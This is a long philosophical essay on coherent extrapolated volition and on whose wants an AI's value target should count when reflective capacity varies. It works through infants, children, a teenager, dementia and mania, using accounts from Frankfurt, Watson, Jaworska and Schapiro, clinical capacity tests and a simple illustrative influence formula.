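# Whose volition counts when reflective capacity comes in degrees: thresholds and weights for an AI's target

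## Why an AI that follows people's volition must decide whose counts

AI alignment is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence pursue the aims its designers intend, and it includes the question of what those aims should be. A fixed list of instructions looks dangerous for a system far more capable than any human, because the people who write the list may be mistaken or leave something out. Some researchers have therefore proposed an indirect target, under which the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on that. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004.

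Any proposal for an AI that follows people's volition needs a list of the people whose wants the AI consults. Living humans differ greatly in reflective capacity, the ability to assess one's own wants and to hold some of them as values. A newborn has almost none. Most adults have a good deal, though illness can take it away temporarily or permanently. The question is whether and how these differences should affect a person's place on the list.

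### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box, but the friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but disappoint him, because he wants the box only for the diamond. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B all along.

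When we say that Fred wants box B, we imagine a slightly different Fred, who knows where the diamond is, and predict his choice. This is extrapolation, though the step is so small here that nobody notices taking it. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed, had time to consider more arguments, and knew themselves better. The last two conditions come from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a reference site about alignment. It illustrates self-knowledge with a campaigner against green shoes who believes the campaign springs from kindness, but would drop it on seeing how much bitterness lay behind it.

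Yudkowsky next gives an example with much longer steps, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Different possible Freds would reach different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Yet today's Fred already has wishes that bear on the matter. He does not know what a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to turn his into paperclips. A person, including a child of four, can lack almost every relevant concept and still have wants that an AI ought to heed.

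### What CEV asks for

CEV applies the same idea to humankind as a whole. Yudkowsky defines it in several short clauses, and the early ones describe how to extrapolate each person. "Knew more" covers Fred and the diamond. "Thought faster" covers conclusions that a person would reach with more time or mental power, such as a simple way to get a banana that someone would see after another week of planning an elaborate one. "Were more the people we wished we were" deals with inner conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" is included because people form their views in company. The AI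 should model how they would influence one another, rather than how each would mature alone.

Other clauses cover how to combine the results. The AI acts where the extrapolations converge and keeps options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made. It looks for wishes that cohere rather than counting votes, so a weak and confused preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and consistent one in 10%. The last two clauses apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. A desire enters a person's volition only if the person would want it to, and the procedure may rewrite or replace itself if the extrapolated people want that.

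Because of that final provision, Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", or starting procedure. Its purpose, he writes, is "not to be the solution, but to ask what solution we want". That solution might be a constitution, a legislature, a quite different AI, or no AI at all. Arbital advises against making CEV the job of the first very capable AI, arguing that it is too complicated to get right on the first attempt.

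### The extrapolation base

A procedure that can correct itself can also change who takes part in it, but only through the decisions of those already taking part. Yudkowsky would begin with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. He concedes that an 80% majority might equally use the first round to disenfranchise the other 20%. Since the procedure can't choose its own first participants, someone must choose them before it begins.

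The extrapolation base is the set of beings whose volitions go into the extrapolation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats it as a free parameter of CEV, meaning that the definition leaves it open and a designer has to fill it in. Even "everybody" is hard to apply. Bostrom asks about embryos, patients with severe dementia, and split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. An embryo has no wants yet, while a patient with severe dementia once had considered wants and may now have only simple ones. It is unclear how many volitions a split-brain patient has, and so whether each half of the brain should have its own weight.

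Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to discover. Designers must therefore decide in advance whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Kevin Baum and Slavkovik reach a similar conclusion in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that combining people's opinions moves a designer's moral commitments elsewhere, often where they are hard to see, rather than removing them.

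A commenter on the Arbital page lists several ways to decide whose volition counts: equal weight for each living person, equal weight for every creature that can plausibly be extrapolated, weight in proportion to present influence in the world, equal weight for all humans who have ever lived, and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. Only the second uses a criterion close to the ability to reflect, and its threshold is very low. Arbital's own answer is all living humans, including very young children.

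### Being a source and being cared about

An AI of this kind can still look after someone who is left out of the base. A person can matter to it in three ways. It may treat the person as a source of volition, so that what they would want helps set its aims. It may protect the person's welfare under a rule that holds whatever anybody wants. Or it may look after the person because people in the base care about them, as it might look after a baby because the parents want it to.

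This is an old distinction in a new form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* contrasts accounts that rest a human being's moral status on individual attributes with accounts that add secondary grounds, under which someone can have full status "by courtesy" or "by proxy". But membership of the base is a narrower question than moral status. Someone can believe that a man in a permanent coma has the same moral status as his doctor and still doubt that the man has a volition for an AI to extrapolate.

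CEV as Yudkowsky wrote it has no independent rule protecting welfare. He refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because he would expect to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He guesses that the extrapolated public would add a bill of rights itself. If so, protection for people left out of the extrapolation base depends on whether the people in it care about them.

If an AI extrapolates only some people's volitions, everyone else's interests count only as far as those people turn out to care about them. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) compares this to extrapolating only the volition of the chief executive whose company builds the AI, or only the volitions of men. On ideal reflection, the executive or the men might come to care about everyone equally, but few people outside the group would accept the arrangement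 on that assurance. Moret is concerned with animals and possible digital minds, and the argument is stronger for them than for humans with low reflective capacity. Moret expects reflective humans to show more consideration to other humans than to animals, and most infants and most people with dementia have relatives whose volitions would be included.

Even so, the excluded person loses something that affection does not replace. Part of the loss is that someone else must use their influence to protect them. According to Arbital, in a version of CEV where extrapolated people bargain with equal shares of influence, those who want animals protected may have to use some of their share for that. Similarly, a mother whose disabled son is outside the base would use some of her share to protect him, while a childless neighbour could use all of hers for other things.

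The larger loss is that the person's own wants, especially the unusual ones, go uncounted. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky proposes that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing about a specific one, though he later makes this rule an optional part of the procedure. Under such a rule, nearly everyone's wish that nobody should torture a confused old man would protect him well. But nobody else shares his wish to go on living in a particular draughty house by the sea, and his family may sincerely believe that he would be better off elsewhere. If he is outside the base, he also cannot object, either now or in any later round that redraws the list of who counts.

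### Four places where capacity could enter

Suppose, then, that a designer thinks reflective capacity ought to make some difference. There are four places to put it, which a little notation keeps apart:

target = A({(wᵢ, E(mᵢ(tᵢ))) : i ∈ B})

Here B is the extrapolation base, mᵢ(tᵢ) is the state of person i's mind at the time tᵢ when the AI reads it, and E is the extrapolation. The person's weight is wᵢ, and A is the rule that combines everything into one target. Capacity can affect B, wᵢ, E or tᵢ. Ruth, an invented example, is a 78-year-old woman with moderate dementia who is clear-headed on most mornings and confused by evening.

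The bluntest way to take capacity into account is to make membership in the base depend on it. In a threshold scheme, the designer sets a minimum capacity, or an age that stands in for it, then counts everyone above the line equally and excludes everyone below it. Ruth may be excluded. A weighted scheme keeps her in the base but lets her influence rise or fall with her capacity, so she might count for 0.4 where her daughter counts for 1. Equal inclusion gives every living human a weight of 1, regardless of capacity.

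Equal inclusion does not guarantee Ruth equal influence, because her capacity can still affect how much her wishes count in the extrapolation. On Yudkowsky's account, agreement counts for more when people back their wishes with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy, and opposition counts for less when it is self-contradictory. If Ruth's wants conflict from hour to hour, she may have very little influence despite her weight of 1, even though no one decided to discount her. Yudkowsky also raises a worse possibility, that the volitions of infants or of people with Alzheimer's disease, taken alone, might not include a wish for rescue. Moret is more hopeful, pointing out that ordinary adults also lack the powers needed to work out their own extrapolated volitions, and that the extrapolation is supposed to supply those powers to everyone.

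It also matters when the AI reads each person's mind. Yudkowsky imagines the AI starting from a complete readout of a person's brain state, or from an approximate model of their mind. If the AI takes this reading only once for everybody, the outcome for Ruth depends heavily on whether it does so at ten in the morning, at nine at night or five years earlier. Moret would have the AI act at each moment on the volitions of the beings who exist at that moment. A continuing process like this suits a child, who will have more to contribute at each later reading, but it suits Ruth badly because each later reading is likely to find less of her mind intact.

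### CEV in 2026

Work published in 2026 mostly treats CEV as a reference point, either to follow or to depart from. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts it as a historical precursor and declines to assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the broader claim that human values do not define a unique and static target. It also separates choosing a target from finding out what people want and from keeping up as their wants change.

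Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree with Yudkowsky that an AI should aim at something better than people's present preferences, but they object that CEV requires "solving the whole extrapolation problem". They would instead train AI to meet fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. This only postpones the question of whose wants count, because they still want AI to adapt to people's differing values wherever those standards allow.

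In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) argues that the extrapolated volition of nearly any human, dictators included, would lead to a far better future than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. Several commenters disagreed, arguing that a taste for cruelty might survive any amount of reflection. Exactly whose volition is included could matter enormously, but it will matter less if human volitions converge as they are extrapolated. Habryka leans towards the optimistic view but still thinks broad representation is important, partly because a race is more likely if the future goes to whoever builds the AI first.

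Hardly any of this writing discusses degrees of capacity. LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate has taken place, has an index page called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that lists nearly seventy posts dated from 2008 to April 2026. None of their titles mentions children, dementia or mental capacity. Titles are weak evidence of what a post contains, but the wider literature is similar. It lists people whose inclusion is in doubt as hard cases and seldom examines them in detail. Ethicists, political theorists and lawyers have worked on such cases for much longer, usually in connection with voting, medical decisions or wills, and most of the useful arguments come from their work.

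## What reflective capacity is

The philosophers who have studied reflective capacity most closely wanted to explain free will, why adults may decide things for children, or how to treat patients with dementia. They agree that a person can want something without endorsing it. They disagree about what endorsing a want involves, and therefore about who can do it. Five invented people help to show where the accounts differ.

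Mina is six months old. Theo is nine. He loves the family's old dog and is ashamed of how often he hits his younger brother. Leila is fifteen. She gave up meat last year and can defend the decision, but her life plans change every few months. Walter is seventy-five and has moderate Alzheimer's disease. He can't name the month, but he volunteers for research because he wants to help other people with the disease, and he gets upset when staff turn him away. Clare is forty and normally careful with money. She is in a manic episode, has barely slept for a week and is about to put her savings into a restaurant.

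### Wanting to be moved by a want

*Free Will* (Watson, 1982) reprints a 1971 essay by Harry Frankfurt and a 1975 essay by Watson, which are the starting point for much later work on the subject. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a "first-order desire" and a desire about one's own desires a "second-order desire". For Frankfurt, a person's will is whichever first-order desire moves them to act, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular desire be one's will. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take the drug. This doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

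Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton". He describes two addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. One hates his craving and fights it every time, but loses. The other, a wanton, may also have conflicting desires, but has no view about which one he should act on. A wanton can be clever and make elaborate plans to get what he wants, but he never considers whether his wants are worth having.

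All very young children are wantons on this account, and adults can be wanton more or less often, so the capacity comes in degrees. The standard is fairly easy to meet, because Frankfurt does not require a second-order volition to be moral or well considered, and he allows that someone may form one on a whim. Theo meets it whenever he wishes that his affection for his brother would win out over his temper. Awkwardly, Clare also meets it, because she is thrilled by her new ambition and wants nothing to hold it back. Walter is harder to place, because judging a desire requires keeping it in mind and stepping back from it, and dementia tends to damage those abilities fairly early.

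### Valuing and desiring

Watson doubts that higher-order desires can explain why some wants are more truly a person's own. A second-order volition is only another desire, and someone could be as indifferent to it as the wanton is to a craving. A third-order desire would have the same problem. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Watson finds this arbitrary, and adds that if commitment is what matters, a person could commit directly to a course of action without forming any view about desires.

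Watson draws the line between desiring and valuing instead. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet while seeing no good in doing so. To value something is to think it good, and he holds that this judgement can itself move a person to act. A person's values are the principles and ends they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. Together these make up the person's standpoint. People can reject part of their standpoint, but only by relying on another part.

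Watson concedes that few people have a worked-out conception of the good life, but he thinks we all have some longer-term aims and some principles we would defend. Leila certainly does. Theo has a principle or two, mostly about fairness, and hardly any long-term aims. Walter would struggle to state any aims or principles, so on a strict reading he doesn't meet Watson's standard.

Watson also points out that the content of a want does not show whether it is a value. A man may want to eat because he is hungry, because he enjoys eating or because he thinks he ought to stay healthy, so even a complete list of his wants would not identify his values. To identify them, an AI would need to know where each want came from and how it fitted with his other aims.

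The other point is that some desires affect a person's judgement while they last, so that their objects seem worth pursuing only then. Watson says drugs and alcohol can have the same effect, and mania seems to as well. Clare now thinks the restaurant is the most worthwhile thing she could do, but she would not have thought so a month ago and will probably regret it in a month. Watson's account therefore gives an AI a reason to discount her desire for the restaurant without denying that she has values.

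An AI could easily push this reasoning too far. *Caring, minimal autonomy, and the limits of liberalism* discusses a patient whose choice contradicted his professed values, which can tempt a doctor to intervene. It argues that people who choose against their own values may still be exercising their autonomy, and that it is hard for anyone else to judge when they are not. Clare's sleeplessness and the sudden change in her behaviour are much stronger evidence that something has gone wrong than the mere fact that a choice is out of character.

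### Caring without reflection

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska keeps the distinction between valuing and desiring but requires much less of the person who values. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), she argues that people value something when they think it would be a mistake to stop wanting it, and when their sense of their own worth depends on living up to it. Unlike the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, she does not require them to grasp their life as a whole. One of her cases is a patient who, like Walter, took part in research to help others. On her account, Walter can value helping others even though he could not say how it fits into his life as a whole.

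Jaworska (2007), in *Caring and Internality*, lowers the requirement again. She observes that young children and people with Alzheimer's disease can care about things. For Jaworska, caring is a lasting pattern of feelings, desires and plans centred on one object. Theo is delighted when the dog eats well and frightened when it limps, and he makes a neighbour promise to check on it while the family is away. His desire for sweets, by contrast, is gone within the hour. Jaworska argues that a motive can be internal, meaning truly the person's own, because it belongs to such a pattern, even if the person has not reflected on it or judged its object to be good.

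Many children much younger than Theo would meet this standard. Mina, who is six months old, has strong attachments but makes no plans around them, so she probably falls short. Clare still cares about whatever she cared about last month, but her enthusiasm for the restaurant, though intense, has not lasted long enough to count as caring.

An addict's craving can last for years and shape a whole life, so Jaworska's account must explain why a pattern of emotion should represent a person any more than a craving does. The explanation has to rely on the fact that caring connects many parts of a person's psychology. An addict who hates the drug plans around it, but does not worry about its welfare or grieve when it is gone. This seems right for clear cases, but obsessions and attachments to people who harm us are still open to dispute.

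### Having a voice of one's own

Tamar Schapiro's standard is the hardest to meet. In a 1999 paper that PLATO's *What Is a Child* summarises and disputes, she compares a child to a people with no common political authority. The child's desires conflict, and nothing within the child yet has the authority to decide between them. An adult has "pulled herself together" and can speak in her own voice. She has what Schapiro calls a character, a basic structure that determines how she pursues her desires while dealing with other people on acceptable terms.

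In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro distinguishes two reasons for overruling children. They may make bad choices, or they may not yet be able to make choices that are fully their own. She argues that only the second justifies overruling them, because we think adults are entitled to make bad choices. A child produces an action when her own beliefs and desires cause it, but to be its author, she must also be in a position to claim it as representing her and to take responsibility for it before others. Until then, her views have what Schapiro describes as consultative force, so adults should listen to them but have the final say.

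On this account, Theo's choices are not yet his own. Leila is closer, although Schapiro thinks adolescents are typically still in search of themselves. Schapiro also imagines a friend who, during severe depression, decides to leave a job that she otherwise enjoys. If other people may interfere, it is because the illness has taken over the faculties with which the friend normally makes her own choices. This suggests that Schapiro would say something similar about Clare, since mania could have the same effect. Walter does not fit the comparison with childhood, because he had a settled character for decades. Schapiro's argument leaves open how much of that character he could lose before his choices stopped being his own.

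The PLATO article, written by someone who does philosophy with children, reports that children can reflect reliably and are often clear and consistent about how they choose among their desires. It also points out that many adults are still looking for a plan of life. Schapiro's later paper partly answers these points, since it defends adult authority as a general practice and does not claim that the practice fits every individual. That may be enough for a family or a school, but a general practice is a poor substitute for individual assessment when an AI can examine each mind separately.

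### Four abilities for a single decision

Doctors usually have the narrower task of judging whether a particular patient can consent to a particular treatment now. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso identified four abilities that bear on this judgement, and clinicians have since built tests around them. The four are understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning by comparing the options and their consequences, and expressing a choice.

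None of the four abilities requires a person to ask whether a desire is worth having. Two of them, understanding and the ability to express a choice, concern only the decision at hand. Appreciation is closer to self-knowledge, since a patient who denies being ill lacks it, but it requires patients to know their situation rather than assess their desires. Reasoning is the closest to reflection, because people usually compare options by what matters to them, but Frankfurt's clever wanton could reason perfectly well by asking which option would satisfy his strongest desire.

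A person can therefore have either decision-making capacity or reflective capacity without the other. A wanton might have all four abilities. Walter has a lasting wish to help with research, yet he may well be unable to give valid consent to a study. According to *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, even relatively mild Alzheimer's disease significantly impairs the capacity to consent to research. Karlawish (2008) suggests in *Measuring Decision-Making Capacity in Cognitively Impaired Individuals* that measures of decision-making capacity could help researchers to stage dementia. They may be useful for that, but they are the wrong measures for deciding how much Walter's volition should count, because they don't measure reflective capacity.

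### What reflective capacity is not

The clever wanton also shows that reflective capacity is different from intelligence. It differs from consciousness too, since Mina feels hunger and pain without having any view about them. It also differs from good judgement, since Leila may reflect at length on a plan and still make a reckless choice, which is just as much hers as a sensible one would be.

The potential to develop reflective capacity is the most tempting substitute for the capacity itself, because it would include infants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood*, the still dominant view of a child as an immature specimen with the potential to become a mature one goes back to Aristotle. Mina has that potential, but Walter does not, because his disease is progressive. Counting potential would therefore rank Mina above Walter, even though he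 has much more reflective capacity now. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking autonomy in Alzheimer’s disease* treats autonomy as a spectrum along which people can move back as well as forward, with the capacity to value near the minimal end. This describes Walter's present position without treating him as a child.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each standard to the five people. Most of the verdicts are inferences from what the philosophers wrote about similar cases, and real people of the same age or diagnosis vary a lot.

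| | Second-order volitions | Values, read strictly | Caring | Settled standpoint | Clinical abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mina, six months | No | No | Probably not | No | None |
| Theo, nine | Yes | In part | Yes | No | For simple decisions |
| Leila, fifteen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | For many decisions |
| Walter, moderate Alzheimer's | Uncertain | Probably not | Yes | Unclear | Probably not for research consent |
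| Clare, manic episode | Yes | Yes, but her present judgement is distorted | Yes | Suspended | Often impaired, especially appreciation |

The accounts nearly agree about Mina and Leila. They disagree less about Clare than the table suggests, because every account except Frankfurt's offers some reason to set the restaurant aside, and her difficulty should pass. They disagree seriously only about Theo and Walter, who both care deeply about something but couldn't say much about how it fits into a whole life. In a healthy adult, the ability to assess one's wants usually goes together with the ability to hold some of them as values. In Theo and Walter, the ability to value is much stronger than the ability to assess, so the verdict depends on which one an account treats as essential.

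### Which account a volition-based target needs

Yudkowsky's example of Fred and Steve is a good argument for a demanding standard. Fred's hatred is excluded from his volition only because he himself hopes to outgrow it. If Fred were a wanton, the AI would find a hatred and a reluctance to kill, and Fred would have no view about which should give way. The AI would have to settle the conflict by its own standard or its designers'. The result might be humane, but it would be odd to call it Fred's volition. Schapiro's distinction between producing and authoring an action extends this worry beyond Fred, since an AI that acts on wants that merely occur in people has not shown that it is following those people.

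The case for a minimal standard builds on Moret's point that extrapolation is meant to supply the powers people lack. Requiring Theo and Walter to have those powers already would be like refusing to tell Fred where the diamond is unless he already knew. But added knowledge cannot give a person something to care about. Walter can no longer work out which studies would do most for other patients, but an AI could do that for him, and it would be serving a purpose that is recognisably his.

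Watson's criticism of Frankfurt also supports the minimal side, although Watson's own standard is demanding. If second-order volitions have authority only when the person cares about them, then caring is more basic than second-order volition. Fred's hope of outgrowing his hatred counts because he cares about it, and the fact that it is a desire about a desire adds little.

Caring alone does not settle every conflict. Suppose Theo's dog is in pain and the vet advises putting it down. Theo wants the dog to live and not to suffer, but he may have no settled view about which matters more, and more information might not help him. Adults facing the same decision often have no settled view either, and Watson accepts that a person's standpoint may contain conflicts that nothing can resolve. An AI would have to fill in some priorities for Theo and his parents alike, though more for Theo.

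A volition-based target therefore needs the minimal account to establish whether someone has a volition of their own, and the more demanding accounts to estimate how much that person's mind indicates about where reflection should lead. Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts are both useful for the estimate. Schapiro's is less useful, because authorship is a standing people have in relation to one another, which a brain readout would not reveal. Her argument also does not support ignoring children altogether, since she thinks adults must listen to them and govern them in ways that help them become independent.

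Even the minimal account excludes newborns, who certainly do not care about anything in Jaworska's sense, and it probably excludes Mina for the same reason. Counting them, as Arbital does, requires a reason that does not depend on their present reflective capacity.

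## What extrapolation can do with a partly formed or damaged mind

Moret's point that extrapolation supplies the powers people lack suggests that Mina's present capacity makes no difference. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Extrapolation supplies knowledge, time to think and maturity.
2. Nobody needs to have at the start what extrapolation will supply.
3. So designers need not exclude any living person for lacking these things.

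Yudkowsky comes close to this argument when he considers whether the volitions of wiser people should count for more. He replies that even the best people may not be good enough, so the AI would have to extrapolate them too, and he asks why it shouldn't then extrapolate everyone. If the wisest adult alive would still need a lot of extrapolation, being wiser than a nine-year-old may not matter much.

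### What extrapolation supplies

Yudkowsky describes the ideal that the AI would approximate as adding new knowledge to your mind, having you think for a year, and seeing what your opinion would be after fifty years of growing up.

Inserting knowledge is the easiest of these to make precise. Yudkowsky explains one method in a comment on a LessWrong post in which crazy88 and a co-author compare CEV with older theories of what is good for a person. The AI models how someone makes decisions, separates their ultimate values from their factual beliefs, replaces those beliefs with its own and runs the decision again. This works for Theo when he only lacks knowledge. If he wants to cheer the dog up with chocolate, the AI knows that chocolate is poisonous to dogs and that Theo wants this one to live, so it concludes that he would not want to feed it chocolate. But Mina has few beliefs to replace,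 and more time to think would not help her unless she also grew up during that time.

Growing up is a different kind of change because it alters what people value as well as what they know. So the first premise is true of maturity only if the AI has some way to choose among the adults a child could become.

The second premise has a limit too. Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation has to climb from the "foothills" of the present self. An AI can ask what you would mean by wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question again to the slightly wiser person who results. Each round relies on the judgement the previous round produced, and the first relies on yours. The AI can't simply ask what you would mean by wisdom if you were wiser, because that question is circular. Theo can supply a rough starting point, since he has opinions about which of his relatives are sensible, but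 Mina can't.

### Who chooses the upbringing

The main objection to the argument is that a starting mind has to determine the direction of its own growth, and an infant's mind may not. Suppose Mina's parents are devout and her aunt is not. The Mina raised by her parents and the Mina raised by her aunt may disagree about most of what matters to either of them. An adult's extrapolation can also branch, but the adult's commitments make some branches more faithful than others.

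According to LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory, the theory has to separate valid arguments from things that merely change someone's mind, such as a rotating pattern that hacks the brain, and it draws the line where the person would draw it on reflection. But a baby becomes an adult mostly through food, affection, language and imitation rather than argument, and Mina has no view about which of these are proper influences. Somebody else must choose her simulated upbringing, and that choice will determine much of what her own mind was supposed to determine.

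The obvious choice, simulating the upbringing Mina is likely to have, creates two problems. The simulated Mina would partly echo her parents, who are already in the base. What happens to her also depends on what the AI does, which the extrapolation is meant to settle.

Yudkowsky worries that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and he notes that ruling out such simulations could limit the extrapolation's accuracy or bias it systematically. The problem would probably be worse for infants than for adults, because the AI would have to model decades of development before it reached any opinions worth consulting.

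As crazy88 and the co-author distinguish them, an idealised agent has certain good qualities, however anyone arrives at them, while an extrapolated agent results from a process that begins with a particular person. If Mina's mind leaves the course of that process largely undetermined, an AI may end up describing a generic well-informed adult and calling it Mina. Counting that adult would not represent her. It would add one more average human to the base, though this seems harmless.

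### Super-infants and required growth

Yudkowsky discusses infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease while explaining why he would not give each individual a separate wish. He fears that an AI that applied a philosophy of individual choice too literally would develop whatever it found in a six-month-old and produce a "super-infant", a mind that had grown more powerful without becoming an adult human one. He points out that the idea that babies should become adults belongs to their genes and their parents, not to the babies' own psychology.

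Yudkowsky suggests that a distant civilisation, used to far stranger minds, might see nothing wrong with letting infants go their own way instead of becoming human. Or humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require any mind outside it to grow into it, so that a six-year-old would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go next. Yudkowsky thinks that diverting infants from becoming human would be "following philosophy off a cliff", but he leaves the question open and would let the extrapolated majority correct him. He objects that extrapolating each individual separately would settle the question in advance, because nothing outside the infant could count except through the infant's own extrapolated volition.

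The passage therefore supports extrapolating humanity together and gives no reason to remove infants from the base. It does show that including them carries some risk, since CEV also models individuals before looking for agreement between them. One reason Arbital gives for leaving out other mammals is that they might be weird when extrapolated, and a super-infant might be just as weird. Arbital's reasons for including very young children do not depend on what their minds contain: ignoring powerless living people seems worse than ignoring the dead, the children will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary.

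Required growth would reduce the weirdness. Yudkowsky presents it as something humankind might demand of real children, but a designer could apply it in the extrapolation by running every child forward to adulthood before asking what they want. This suits Theo fairly well, because he already hopes to control his temper and so wants at least part of the growth. It would be imposed on Mina, though nearly all parents impose growth on their children and few people regret it. Requiring growth also means that adults decide what counts as a finished mind before any child's volition enters the calculation.

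### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky suggests three measures of an extrapolation, including spread and muddle, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. For example, the AI may be able to say only that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist discusses a more serious case of the same kind, in which someone will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single.

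Distance depends on how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and on how firm the steps towards it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree with it if it were explained. At medium distance, they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

Mina's volition has enormous spread on nearly every public question. Walter's may have little, because his long life provides so much evidence, though he may be muddled if his wishes change from hour to hour. Distance is harder to apply to either of them. Even the case for vaccinating Mina is at long distance from her, because she cannot follow any explanation. A conclusion that Walter would have accepted immediately at sixty-five may now be beyond him, although it is no stranger than it was. Distance conflates how odd an idea is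 with how much the listener can understand. For Walter, an AI might do better to measure from an earlier self, if it could identify which period of his life to use.

Under Yudkowsky's rule, all three measures weaken prohibitions more slowly than instructions to act. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. This may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, an AI that cannot tell what kind of society Mina would want may still be confident that she would object to losing her sight.

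This scheme is graded but has no capacity test. Mina's volition gives little positive direction because her possible adult selves would want so many different things. The grading also varies with the question. Theo may be very predictable about cruelty to dogs but quite unpredictable about taxes. The grading applies to adults too. Yudkowsky observes that someone unsure what kind of person to become may be unpredictable about hundreds or millions of other decisions.

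Predictability is an imperfect guide to reflective capacity. A thoughtful woman who takes new arguments seriously might be less predictable, and so have more spread, than a dogmatist who ignores them. Some dogmatists would lose influence because their volitions are muddled. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and is still indignant when box A turns out to be empty. A dogmatist who accepted the empty box without complaint would not fit that description and would keep his full influence.

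Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky made these rules optional because he had come to think they might make it too hard for people to agree on large improvements to his starting procedure. Dropping them would remove the extra protection for an infant's "don't". Some caution would remain, because the definition of CEV still requires the AI to leave options open where volitions diverge. Yudkowsky also wants a young AI to leave a problem pending and call a programmer when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic, or else suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess.

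### A worked illustration

An invented formula, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how influence can vary without anyone weighting people by capacity. Let p be the share of a person's possible extrapolations that favour some outcome X. Then:

influence = 2p − 1

Suppose each of a person's possible extrapolations counts as +1 if it favors X and −1 if it opposes X. If a share p of them favor X, the person's average influence is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. If p is 90% for an adult, 70% for a teenager and 50% for an infant, their influences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0. All three are in the base on equal terms, but the infant's influence is zero because its possible selves are evenly split.

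To treat "don't" differently from "do this", suppose the AI uses these figures unchanged when X means preventing something and squares them when X means bringing something about.

| | Share favouring X | Influence on "don't" | Influence on "do this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90% | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Teenager | 70% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Infant | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The adult has twice the teenager's influence over what to prevent and four times as much over what to bring about. These figures depend on the question. If 99% of the infant's possible selves would object to a policy that left her in chronic pain, her influence against it would be 0.98, more than the adult has over X.

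Small influences also add up. If the infant's share were 60%, her influence would be 0.2, and four such infants would balance one adult with an influence of 0.8 in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky notes that an AI may predict a population much more reliably than any single member of it, so infants could be more informative together than individually. Suppose each of a million babies had an independent 70% chance of growing into someone who favoured X. The AI could not predict which ones would, but the total would almost certainly fall within 1,500 of 700,000. Real babies' eventual views would not be independent, because a change in schooling or religion could shift a whole generation.

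### When the adviser is very unlike the person

In their LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author compare CEV with older theories that identify what is good for a person with what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" views. The co-authors emphasise that CEV has an easier job in one respect, because it needs only a good enough estimate of what people want, while a philosophical theory has to define a person's good correctly in every case. Even so, some objections to the philosophical theories become more serious when the adviser is a healthy adult and the person being advised is a baby or has dementia.

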